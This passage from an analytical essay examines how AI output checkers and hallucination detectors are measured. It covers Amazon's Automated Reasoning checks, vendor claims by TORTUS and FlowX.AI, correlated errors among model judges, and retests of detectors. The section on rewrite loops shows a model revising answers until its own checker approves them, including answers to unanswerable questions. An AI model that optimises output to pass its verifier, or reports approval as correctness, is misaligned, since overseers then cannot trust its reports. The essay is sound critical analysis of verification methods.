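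In the extreme case, where all three runs always agree, the test contains 563 observations and three or four false approvals. The interval then widens to roughly 0.1% to 1.8%, so soundness could be as low as 98.2%. Only the 186 wrong items can produce false approvals. On the same assumption, the share of wrong answers approved could be as high as about 5%, compared with the 1.8% observed.

Even 563 may be too high, because the 172 altered answers share their questions with correct answers, and all the items come from 59 documents. A single mistranslated rule can affect every question about its document, much as one easy list of statements affected all seven models in Balogun's weekend test. A better analysis would calculate the interval using documents rather than decisions as the sampling units. Testers would learn more about performance on new policies by adding documents than by running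 the same questions a fourth time.

### Correcting the rules by hand

Amazon expects customers to correct the translated rules before relying on them, so the main test may understate the results a careful customer would get. The researchers tested the effect of correction by comparing an automatic translation of the airline Ryanair's refund policy with a version that people had revised. They used 62 test cases, drawn in roughly equal parts from the policy's own sentences, from questions and answers written by a language model, and from questions and answers written by three people.

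| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
| After human revision | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

Revision raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and soundness from 96.8% to 100%. The gain in recall is large enough to take seriously. The absence of false approvals after revision is weaker evidence, because only 18 cases could have produced one, which puts the zero-failure bound at 15%. Both false approvals came from the unrevised version, but that would happen about one time in four even if revision made no difference to false approvals.

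The test also wasn't fully held out, because the people revising the rules ran some of the cases as they worked. Only about a third remained unseen. If wrong answers were spread evenly, about six of the unseen cases were wrong answers. Even with no errors on those six, the true error rate on wrong answers could be as high as 39%.

The work took several person-hours for one airline's refund rules, and some of it involved problems in the policy itself. The policy opens by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions. The automatic translation turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions, which conflicted with another rule granting refunds to passengers denied boarding. The checker reported "impossible" for a question about this and identified both rules, which helped the revisers find the fault. The policy also offers a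 possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, without making clear whether that includes passengers who flew anyway. Someone at the airline has to decide what that sentence means, because a solver can't.

The researchers expect similar difficulties with tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions. They also mention that checking an answer adds a delay of 5 to 15 seconds on average.

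Amazon has since automated part of the revision. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that takes test questions from customers and identifies the policy changes needed to pass them. This saves labour, but those questions are no longer held out, so the customer needs a second set to evaluate the revised policy.

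### Wrong translations that produce the expected verdict

In the park example, the answer depends on how the tax rule is translated into logic. Amazon's calculation applies the 10% tax to what the visitor spends. If the park meant to tax the full admission fee, the trip would cost $35.94 with credits and $35.75 without them, and the chatbot's "not enough" would be correct. The phrase "final expense" fits Amazon's reading better, but the solver would draw valid conclusions from either version of the rule. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics have the same limit, since a proof checker certifies only the formal statement.

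Some mistranslations produce a strange verdict, which makes them easier to notice, but others don't. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that run without errors and give the same verdict as a reference translation but differ from it in meaning. In their simplest example, the translator writes "less than" instead of "greater than". Each version is true for some numbers, so the solver reports "satisfiable" for both, and the verdict alone can't show which translation is right.

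In their data, 260 of the 950 translations that language models wrote for 197 problems had the expected verdict but a different meaning from the reference. That figure probably overstates the number of real mistakes, because the reference translations were imperfect and sometimes left out a condition that the text supports. When the researchers asked three Claude models to review a sample that included 70 such cases, a majority of them agreed with the strict label on only about half. All three models come from one company, so their opinion doesn't settle the matter. Four of the eight authors also worked on Amazon's paper, so this is a useful account of the weakness from people who know the system, but not an independent test of it.

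Amazon's main protection is requiring three translations to agree. Singh and colleagues found that agreement helps identify faithful translations. In their benchmark, a vote among five samples ranked a faithful translation above an unfaithful one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the solver's verdict alone and 96% for a model they had trained for the purpose. But checking for agreement can't catch a misreading that all the translators share.

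*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), another AWS paper, gives a realistic example: "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A translator could take this to mean that any valid credential is enough, that both sides must present certificates, or that the request also needs a signed token with permission for payments. All three readings are reasonable, and the right one depends on the service. Experts reviewed the most common translation of each of 20 security requirements and judged five of them unsafe. By default, Amazon's checks require all translations to agree, not just a majority, so the 25% figure doesn't carry over to them, but the experiment shows that the most common translation can be wrong.

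Acar and Goldweber propose arranging the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest and asking a language model about one small difference at a time. Their method was safe in all 20 cases, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. In another 152 statements, they confirmed three unsafe choices, but they may have missed others because they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged.

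Well-formed translations can also be mostly wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal language for planning. Of its translations, 96.1% followed the language's grammar, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. The benchmark used older models and a different formal language, so these figures don't estimate how well Amazon's current product performs. But they show why a low rate of translation failures, such as Amazon's five in 1,689, isn't evidence that the translations are faithful.

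Customers influence how accurately the system translates text into logic. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the plain-language descriptions of the variables are the most important factor in translation accuracy, and vague descriptions lead to ambiguous or incorrect results. Two companies with the same rulebook could therefore get different error rates from the same product if they describe the variables differently.

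### A small trial outside Amazon

tecRacer, a consultancy that helps companies use AWS, tried the product soon after its launch and described the results in tecRacer's *The cure?*. The author invented a company that insures people against mythical creatures, with rules such as a limit of 50 zombies per incident, and put a handful of questions to the checker twice.

The checker approved the statement that basic insurance doesn't cover 51 zombies in the first run, but returned "translation ambiguous" for the same statement in the second. The article describes the input as identical, although the printed questions differ in one word ("hold" in one, "held" in the other). Either way, the solver is exact but the whole system wasn't repeatable, because language models still do the translating. tecRacer concluded that the logical check works when the models understand the data, and that imprecise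 wording often prevents a translation.

The change was in the safe direction, since the system withheld an approval instead of granting a false one. That fits the low recall in Amazon's own test. But two runs of a few questions can't establish how often verdicts change, and they give almost no evidence about the rate of false approvals. The consultancy also sells help with AWS products, so it isn't a disinterested reviewer, though it published an awkward result.

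No larger independent replication had appeared by early December 2026. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites soundness of over 99%, but that number comes from Amazon's benchmark. Amazon hasn't published its altered version of ConditionalQA, so outsiders can't repeat the original test exactly. Anyone can rent Amazon's service, though, so they could build a comparable test using errors that real chatbots have made. Amazon has also extended the approach to AI agents, previewing a service that checks their actions against formal rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

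## Systems graded by their own checker

Amazon's researchers accept a checker that approves few right answers partly because a model can rewrite whatever the checker doesn't approve. In an appendix, An and colleagues tried this on the ConditionalQA answers. When a checker didn't approve an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it using the checker's objections, and the checker judged the new version, for up to ten rewrites. The researchers ran this loop separately with several checkers, including the three in the table below. The last column covers the 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document.

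| Checker in the loop | Approved at the start | After one rewrite | After up to ten | Unanswerable questions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a single judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| Panel of three model votes | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |

A developer who used the single judge could truthfully report that 99.8% of answers had passed verification. But the three-vote panel judged only 56.3% of the same final answers sound.

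### How a loop finds the checker's mistakes

The checker can approve a rewrite that corrects the error, or one that is still wrong in a way the checker doesn't detect. The loop stops at the first approval in both cases, so it selects answers that the checker accepts, including wrong ones.

Repetition alone increases the number of mistakes. Suppose the document doesn't answer the question, so that every draft is wrong, and the checker approves a wrong draft with probability *a*. The original and ten rewrites give it eleven chances, so the probability that some draft passes is

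1 − (1 − *a*)¹¹.

In Amazon's main test, its checker approved 1.8% of wrong answers. At that rate, it would have an 18% chance of approving at least one of eleven independent wrong drafts. For a checker that approves 5% of wrong answers, the chance would be 43%.

Real rewrites aren't independent, because the model sees the objections. It can use an objection to find a condition in the document that the answer left out, but if the document contains no answer, the model mostly learns which wording to avoid. The single judge was also the model that wrote the rewrites, so reasoning that misled the writer was likely to mislead the judge.

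The checker's final count can't include errors it missed in the answers it approved. This also limits Amazon's result on the policies of six businesses. Three rounds of rewriting raised approvals from 9% to 46%, but the same checker guided the rewriting and produced those percentages.

An audited example from medicine suggests that loops can still improve answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from European cardiology guidelines, uses a verifier to find contradictions with them, and corrects those contradictions. The paper reports 284 audited hallucinations in the first drafts and genuine errors in only 32 final answers, or 1.7% of all answers. Separately, experts confirmed 95% of the claims that the verifier had accepted. The unconfirmed 5% suggest that the 1.7% may be too low, since one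 answer can contain several claims. Only about half of the verifier's objections identified real hallucinations, so much of the system's effort went into challenging correct statements.

### The limits of grading one model with another

The panel approved 56.3% of Amazon's rewritten answers, but this figure doesn't measure how many were right. In the main test, the panel approved only about a third of the answers known to be right, so its refusal is weak evidence of an error. Its approval rate was higher for the rewritten answers, perhaps because rewriting made them clearer, or perhaps because answers tuned to pass one model judge tend to pass others too. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. For the same rewritten answers, soundness was 80.8% according to a judge that examines an answer passage by passage, and 10.3% according to Amazon's own checker.

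The panel's grades also give Amazon's stricter checker less support than its soundness score suggests. The panel rejected 43% of the answers that Amazon's checker approved and 44% of those that the single judge approved. Amazon's checker still scored higher on soundness after rewriting, at 89.9% against 56.3% by the panel's grades, because soundness counts every refusal as a success and Amazon's checker refused three-quarters of the answers.

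The 14 unanswerable questions are better evidence because people labelled them. The single-judge loop approved answers to all 14, which implies, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, that it would approve answers to at least 81% of such questions. Amazon's checker approved only one, which is encouraging, but a checker that approved 23.6% of answers at random would approve one or none about 12% of the time. The annotators also labelled only the questions, not the rewritten answers. It would be reasonable to approve a rewrite that said the document doesn't settle the matter, but the experiment would count that approval as an error.

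### A clinical-note system that checks its own corrections

TORTUS, a British company, sells software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* reports that the company's wrapper, The Shell, "automatically removes 93% of detected hallucinations" and raises the share of notes without hallucinations from 34% to 86%. A hallucination here is content that the consultation doesn't support, so these are claims about faithfulness.

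The Shell, a system from TORTUS, uses programs called verifiers to compare the note with the consultation. When they find an unsupported passage, the system deletes or edits it, and the same verifiers then check the edit. From September 2025, TORTUS ran The Shell on real consultations without changing the notes that doctors received. TORTUS reports that the system removed 92.7% of 193,410 detected hallucinations and resolved every detected problem in 81% of the affected consultations.

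The company describes no human grading of the corrected notes, and its policy is not to store notes or transcripts, so nobody can regrade them now. The 86% is therefore almost certainly the share of notes in which the verifiers themselves flagged no further problems.

A removal rate among detected errors excludes any errors the verifiers miss. Suppose a batch of notes contains 100 hallucinations, the verifiers detect 60, and the system removes 56 of those. The company could correctly report that it had removed 93% of detected hallucinations, although 44 of the original 100 would remain, only four of them detected. There is some reason to expect verifiers to miss errors. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six open models judged hallucinations in medical summaries and agreed only weakly with radiologists, missing some hallucinations and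 reporting others that didn't exist. TORTUS acknowledges that its verifiers don't yet reliably detect subtler errors, such as contradictions within a note. Yet in the same post it promises that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note".

TORTUS's product page for The Shell gives one figure as "92.7% detected hallucinations removed", but another omits the word "detected" and reads "93.1% of hallucinations removed before the note is complete". The page also advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, which it credits to the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. This appears to be the result from Asgari and colleagues in which a change of prompt, not The Shell, reduced the count from four to one.

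A count of hallucinations also doesn't measure what the note omits. Deleting a passage can't add a hallucination, but it can remove something true if the verifiers were wrong, or lose clinical context, as the company acknowledges. The Shell's results include no count of omissions, though TORTUS counted them separately in an earlier study and found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) were missing from the notes, 286 of them major omissions.

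The published totals don't agree either. *Hardening The Shell*, a version of the post signed by Khalil, one of the company's engineers, reports more than 130,000 consultations with at least one detected hallucination, but its chart shows only 81,253 hallucinations before correction. There can't be fewer hallucinations than consultations that contain one, so these figures must describe different sets of notes. The chart shows 5,919 hallucinations after correction, which is again a 92.7% reduction.

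TORTUS also compared its notes with those of three competitors on 50 consultations. It reports that 86% of its own notes were free of hallucinations, compared with 74% for the closest competitor, Tandem. That is 43 notes against 37, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The company says it used consistent detection criteria but doesn't say who or what applied them. If its own verifiers did the grading, the comparison favoured TORTUS, because The Shell had already corrected TORTUS's notes to pass those verifiers' checks.

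MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives a more detailed account. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, published the report and advised on the testing, but TORTUS ran the tests and wrote the case study. The company divided each note into chunks and defined precision as the share of chunks supported by the consultation or by anything the doctor had typed in. On simulated consultations, precision rose from 0.979 to 0.998 when TORTUS switched on The Shell and a filter for typed instructions.

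TORTUS then used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to assess whether each chunk that the company's own check had marked as unsupported could affect a clinical decision. This step couldn't find unsupported chunks that the check had missed. In real consultations, the share of notes with at least one potentially consequential chunk fell from 39% to 17% with The Shell alone, and to 20% with both The Shell and the filter. This suggests that The Shell helps, but even by the company's own checks, at least one note in six still contained an unsupported statement that might affect a patient's care.

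### "Zero hallucination" in six layers

FlowX.AI, which sells AI software to large companies, instead combines several kinds of safeguard. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that any language model can produce unsupported text and that any single detector will miss some of it, so it proposes six layers of safeguards.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
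| Grounded generation | The model answers from approved documents that a search has retrieved. |
| Constrained execution | A fixed workflow limits which steps the model can take. |
| Verification | A model judge and text-matching programs score the output. |
| Abstention | The system declines, searches again or calls a person when scores are low. |
| Traceability | A log records every search and model call. |
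| Continuous oversight | Monitoring looks for falling quality and tests repairs. |

The paper redefines "zero hallucination" as a property that a system enforces, not one that a model possesses. Under this definition, the model may still hallucinate, but no hallucination can reach the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". However, the paper concedes in its list of limitations that some will still escape. A hallucination that gets past every layer reaches the user unseen and unflagged, so a system with any such escapes fails even the redefined standard.

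The paper's main example is a fictional insurer whose system extracts details from claims. Its hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8% on 50 test cases, which leaves four cases with a hallucination. Correctness rises from 72% to 88%, still below the example's own target of 90%. The paper states that these figures are illustrative, so they aren't evidence that the system works. The abstention layer is supposed to stop the remaining errors before anyone acts on them, but the example doesn't show how many it would stop.

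### When miss rates can be multiplied

Răduță and colleagues also state that the escape rate, the share of hallucinations that get through, is the product of the layers' miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of hallucinations, the escape rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This holds only if the layers miss independently, so that the second still catches 90% of what the first missed and the third catches 90% of what the first two missed.

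Suppose instead that 5% of hallucinations get past every layer, perhaps because all the checks rely on the same incorrect retrieved document. Each layer still misses 10% of hallucinations overall, and its remaining misses are independent of the other layers' misses.

| Layers | Escape rate if all misses are independent | Escape rate if 5% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
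| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second layer nearly halves the number of escapes, but the third barely reduces it further. With three layers, the product rule understates the true escape rate by a factor of 50, even though it uses the correct miss rate for each layer. More layers also reduce coverage. If each of three independent layers blocks 10% of right answers, together they block 27%.

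Two of FlowX.AI's six layers, the log and the long-term monitoring, don't belong in the multiplication. They help people investigate and repair failures, but they don't stop the answer in which a failure first occurs.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

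*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the product rule, and the second accounts for correlation between the checkers' errors. If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent, but the true figure could be as high as 5% if the better checker's errors are all shared. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both accept 3.25% instead of 1%. That correlation is about the average the researchers found for models' written verdicts.

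### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore share a larger fraction of their mistakes, even though they make fewer.

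When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A vendor may therefore get an inflated score even when a competitor's model grades its system.

Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families helped little. They used simple classifiers that read truth judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

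The product rule for several layers depends on how often all of them fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on a task close to checking faithfulness, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth with

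*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

where *k* is the number of judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time.

Those figures may overstate the problem for clear-cut facts. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli's estimate of how well independent judges would have done already allowed for differences in difficulty, and those differences explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

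Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so even a vendor that measured the correlation between every pair of its checkers could underestimate how often they all fail together. The answer key might be wrong for a few of the 17, which would also make every model appear to fail.

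*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

That 1.6%, like Chen's 5.2%, measures failure to answer a question, not failure to catch someone else's error. None of these percentages estimates FlowX.AI's escape rate. They show that 5% is a realistic assumption for errors that get past every layer, and that a product of miss rates can't be relied on without evidence that the misses are independent.

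### What layers can add

Correlated errors limit the benefit of layers but don't remove it. If any layer can block an answer, the combined escape rate can't be higher than that of the best layer. The Colombian results also show why a veto can work better than a vote, because one model that gets the answer right can block a mistake that the majority would approve. However, a veto also lets one model's false alarm block a correct answer.

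The case for layering checks is strongest when they fail for different reasons. Răduță and colleagues recognise that a model judge may miss the same errors as the model it checks, so they add a program that looks for extracted values in the source without using a language model. In their worked example, an invoice total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00: 0.30 for appearing in the document, 0.40 for standing beside the label "Total Due", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the amount no longer matches the text and keeps only the 0.30 for format and size. The program can also add up the invoice lines and compare the sum with the total, and a persuasive explanation from the model can't change either result.

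*HalluCXR* (2026) gives such methods some support as graders. The researchers compared two ways of finding hallucinations in models' descriptions of chest X-rays. Measured against human annotations, a keyword program that used reference labels for each image had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.959. A model judge scored 0.907, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.90, and the judge flagged 34 of the 38 answers that contained no hallucination. The program needs reference labels, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient's X-ray, so it is better suited to testing a system than to protecting its users.

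Răduță and colleagues ran a real test of two layers, separate from the fictional insurer. They built a simple version of the matching program and tried it on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people have marked the hallucinations. The scores below use the ranking measure from Li and colleagues' comparison of detectors. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Method | Score |
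|---|---|
| Text matching and arithmetic | 64.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 84.3% |
| Matching averaged with Claude | 84.1% |
| Matching averaged with GPT | 83.7% |

The matching program was much weaker than either judge, and averaging it with a judge didn't help. It did better on text written from structured records (66.7%) than on summaries and answers to questions (about 57%), where a correct statement may be worded differently from the source. When the researchers used matching alone and withheld the half of responses with the weakest support, the share without hallucinations rose from 65.1% to 76.0% among the rest.

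To its credit, the paper reports results that weaken its own argument, and it acknowledges that a plain average is a poor way to combine the two methods. An average lets a confident judge outweigh a failed match, which a veto would prevent. But the paper reports only how well the methods rank responses, not how many hallucinations got past both, which is the number the product rule is supposed to predict. The code and benchmark are public, so anyone can make that count.

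## Hallucination detectors tested again by other researchers

Răduță and colleagues reported a modest score for their own text-matching program, but most researchers who introduce a hallucination detector report better scores. Since 2025 several groups have retested published detectors, as Magesh and colleagues did with legal research products. These groups found that many of the scores depended on how the answers were marked or how the test was built.

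### Two detectors that compare repeated answers

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both rely on the tendency of a model's guesses to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it gave three different birthdays for one man. The operator collects a main answer, then asks the same question several more times with some randomness in how the model chooses its words.

SelfCheckGPT splits the main answer into sentences. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one text contradicts another, compares each sentence with every extra answer. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a sentence's risk score is its average probability of contradiction across the extra answers, and the whole answer gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.

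Semantic entropy ignores wording and groups the extra answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the risk score is

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over the groups. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia five times, with four answers meaning Canberra and one meaning Sydney. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if the model named five different cities. Some versions, including the one Li and colleagues used, give more weight to answers the model considers more probable.

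### What AUROC measures

Both methods produce a risk score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Li and colleagues did. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here is an invented example with five answers.

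| Answer | Risk score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Wrong |
| B | 0.7 | Right |
| C | 0.6 | Wrong |
| D | 0.4 | Right |
| E | 0.1 | Right |

Pairing each wrong answer (A and C) with each right one (B, D and E) gives six pairs. The detector ranks A above all three right answers, and C above D and E but not B. It therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

If whoever marks the answers mistakenly labels B as wrong, the three answers marked wrong outrank the other two, and the AUROC rises to 1, although the detector hasn't changed. Marking errors can also lower the AUROC, but they raise it whenever the detector makes the same errors.

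### Correct answers marked as hallucinations

Marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that its inventor designed for summaries. A program finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps, and calculates

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference).

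Researchers commonly treat any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29, and is counted as a hallucination. If the reference is "Charles Darwin", the wrong answer "Charles Dickens" scores 0.5 and passes.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared this marking with human judgement. Three people assessed each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to real Google queries. They considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

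They then scored six detectors against both kinds of marking. The table shows four of them, with each AUROC averaged over three sets of questions. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were according to its own predictions. EigenScore and eRank use the model's internal activity.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B, word overlap | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini |
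|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy was the top detector for both models under GPT-4o-mini's marking, but for neither under word overlap. Switching from word overlap to GPT-4o-mini lowered some scores, but two of the four detectors scored slightly higher for Llama.

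The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%. It comes from perplexity with Mistral on the Google queries, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divided the drop by the new score; dividing it by the original score gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing would score 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

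Answer length explains much of this. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words falls below the 0.3 ROUGE-L threshold, even if it is right. A detector that gives long answers high risk scores will therefore agree with ROUGE-L. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. After four repetitions, one AUROC under word-overlap marking rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

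Length also has some real predictive value, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. When GPT-4o-mini marked the answers and each prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, higher than every detector except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, average length gave 0.721 and beat only eRank. The variation in length gave 0.751 for Llama but only 0.610 for Mistral. An operator would need some marked answers to know which length measure to use, so length is a good baseline but not a ready-made substitute for a detector.

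GPT-4o-mini's marking is also imperfect, since about a quarter of its hallucination labels in the human study were wrong. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could be scored as correct for flagging an answer in which the model said it didn't know.

### Test sets that contain the answer

Even a perfectly marked test is unreliable if its input contains the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six public test sets. In four of the sets, the model's input includes both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, which a chatbot's users never supply. A detector that reads the model's internal activity may then respond to the wording of the supplied text rather than to any sign that the model was about to make something up.

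ChatGPT was told to write the hallucinated answers in HaluEval, one of the four sets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a simple program that compares only the wording of the answers and has no access to the model being tested, and it scored 0.98 on this set. Their own detector, DRIFT, which learns from changes in the model's internal activity between layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

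Leakage doesn't explain every published score. The leak helped detectors that could learn from the supplied text, but the others did badly even with it present. SelfCheckGPT reached only 0.43 on HaluEval, and many of the other methods were close to 0.5.

The paper is also inconsistent about RAGTruth, the collection that Răduță and colleagues used. According to its text, no method scored above 0.57, but its main table lists one at 0.78. HaluBench is supposed to be free of leakage, yet the wording-only program scored 0.77 there, so the best detectors' 0.91 may owe something to wording too. The drop on HaluEval is better evidence because it concerns one detector and one source of questions. Another table gives DRIFT's original score as 0.91 instead of 0.96, but the drop is large either way.

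Test questions can also leak into training data. Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that the accuracy of one guardrail, a model that screens requests for harmful content, fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. A model trained on text that includes the public prompts and their labels can recall those labels, which doesn't help it with new prompts. Leakage could explain the drop, but the new prompts were also of different kinds and far fewer were harmless, so a guardrail that approved everything would have scored just 7% on them.

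### A reversal based on seventeen right answers

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) asked whether an engineer can rely on published rankings to choose a detector. They tested four detectors on two small models, compressed to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without looking anything up, and the detectors that compare answers used five extra sampled answers per question. Brackets show 95% intervals.

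| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between repeated answers | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| The model's own word probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy ranked last for Llama and first for Qwen. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.80, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means exact opposites. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". Five of the six pairs of detectors did reverse order, but the reversal isn't complete because word overlap beat SelfCheckGPT on both models.

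Four detectors can finish in 24 different orders. One is the exact reverse of the first order, and three more differ from that reverse by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a correlation of −0.80. So if the second order were random, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur in 4 cases out of 24, or one time in six.

The scores are also too imprecise to establish either ranking of the detectors. The marking program counted only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's as right. Qwen's 5 right answers and 195 wrong ones make 975 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each right answer appears in a fifth of them. The gap between the best and worst detectors on Qwen was 0.036, or about 35 pairs. A detector could close that gap by moving one right answer past 35 wrong ones.

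Mittal and Mittal disclose the small numbers and present the result as a counterexample, not a general law. But even a counterexample requires the two orders to differ, and these data can't establish that they do. The correlation compares two small models with each other and includes no ranking from the original publications on larger models.

They had registered a prediction that the word-overlap baseline would fall within the 95% interval of at least one of the two more elaborate sampling methods, for at least one of the two models. It did so for both models. But the intervals were up to 0.36 wide, so the prediction was very likely to hold, and the finding that the methods were "statistically indistinguishable" mostly reflects the small size of the test. The baseline also needs the same five extra answers, so its only saving is that it doesn't have to run the model that compares meanings.

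The low number of right answers might be a marking problem. The marking program tidied the text and looked for an exact match, then fell back on a measure of word overlap, so it may have marked correct answers wrong when they were written as full sentences. Mittal and Mittal recommend comparing a marking program's results with published accuracy figures, but cite none for these questions.

They did make that comparison for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A different overlap program marked about 60% of answers as right, twice what they say models of this size normally achieve, and all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. They blame the marking, which is probably part of the explanation. But when Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark the uncompressed Llama model's answers on TruthfulQA, SelfCheckGPT still scored only 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.54.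 Misconceptions are hard to detect by checking whether repeated answers disagree.

A failed replication needs as much data as the original result. Here, adding easier questions would have helped more than adding difficult ones. If a model got half of 200 questions right, there would be 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare, and each answer would appear in only 1% of them.

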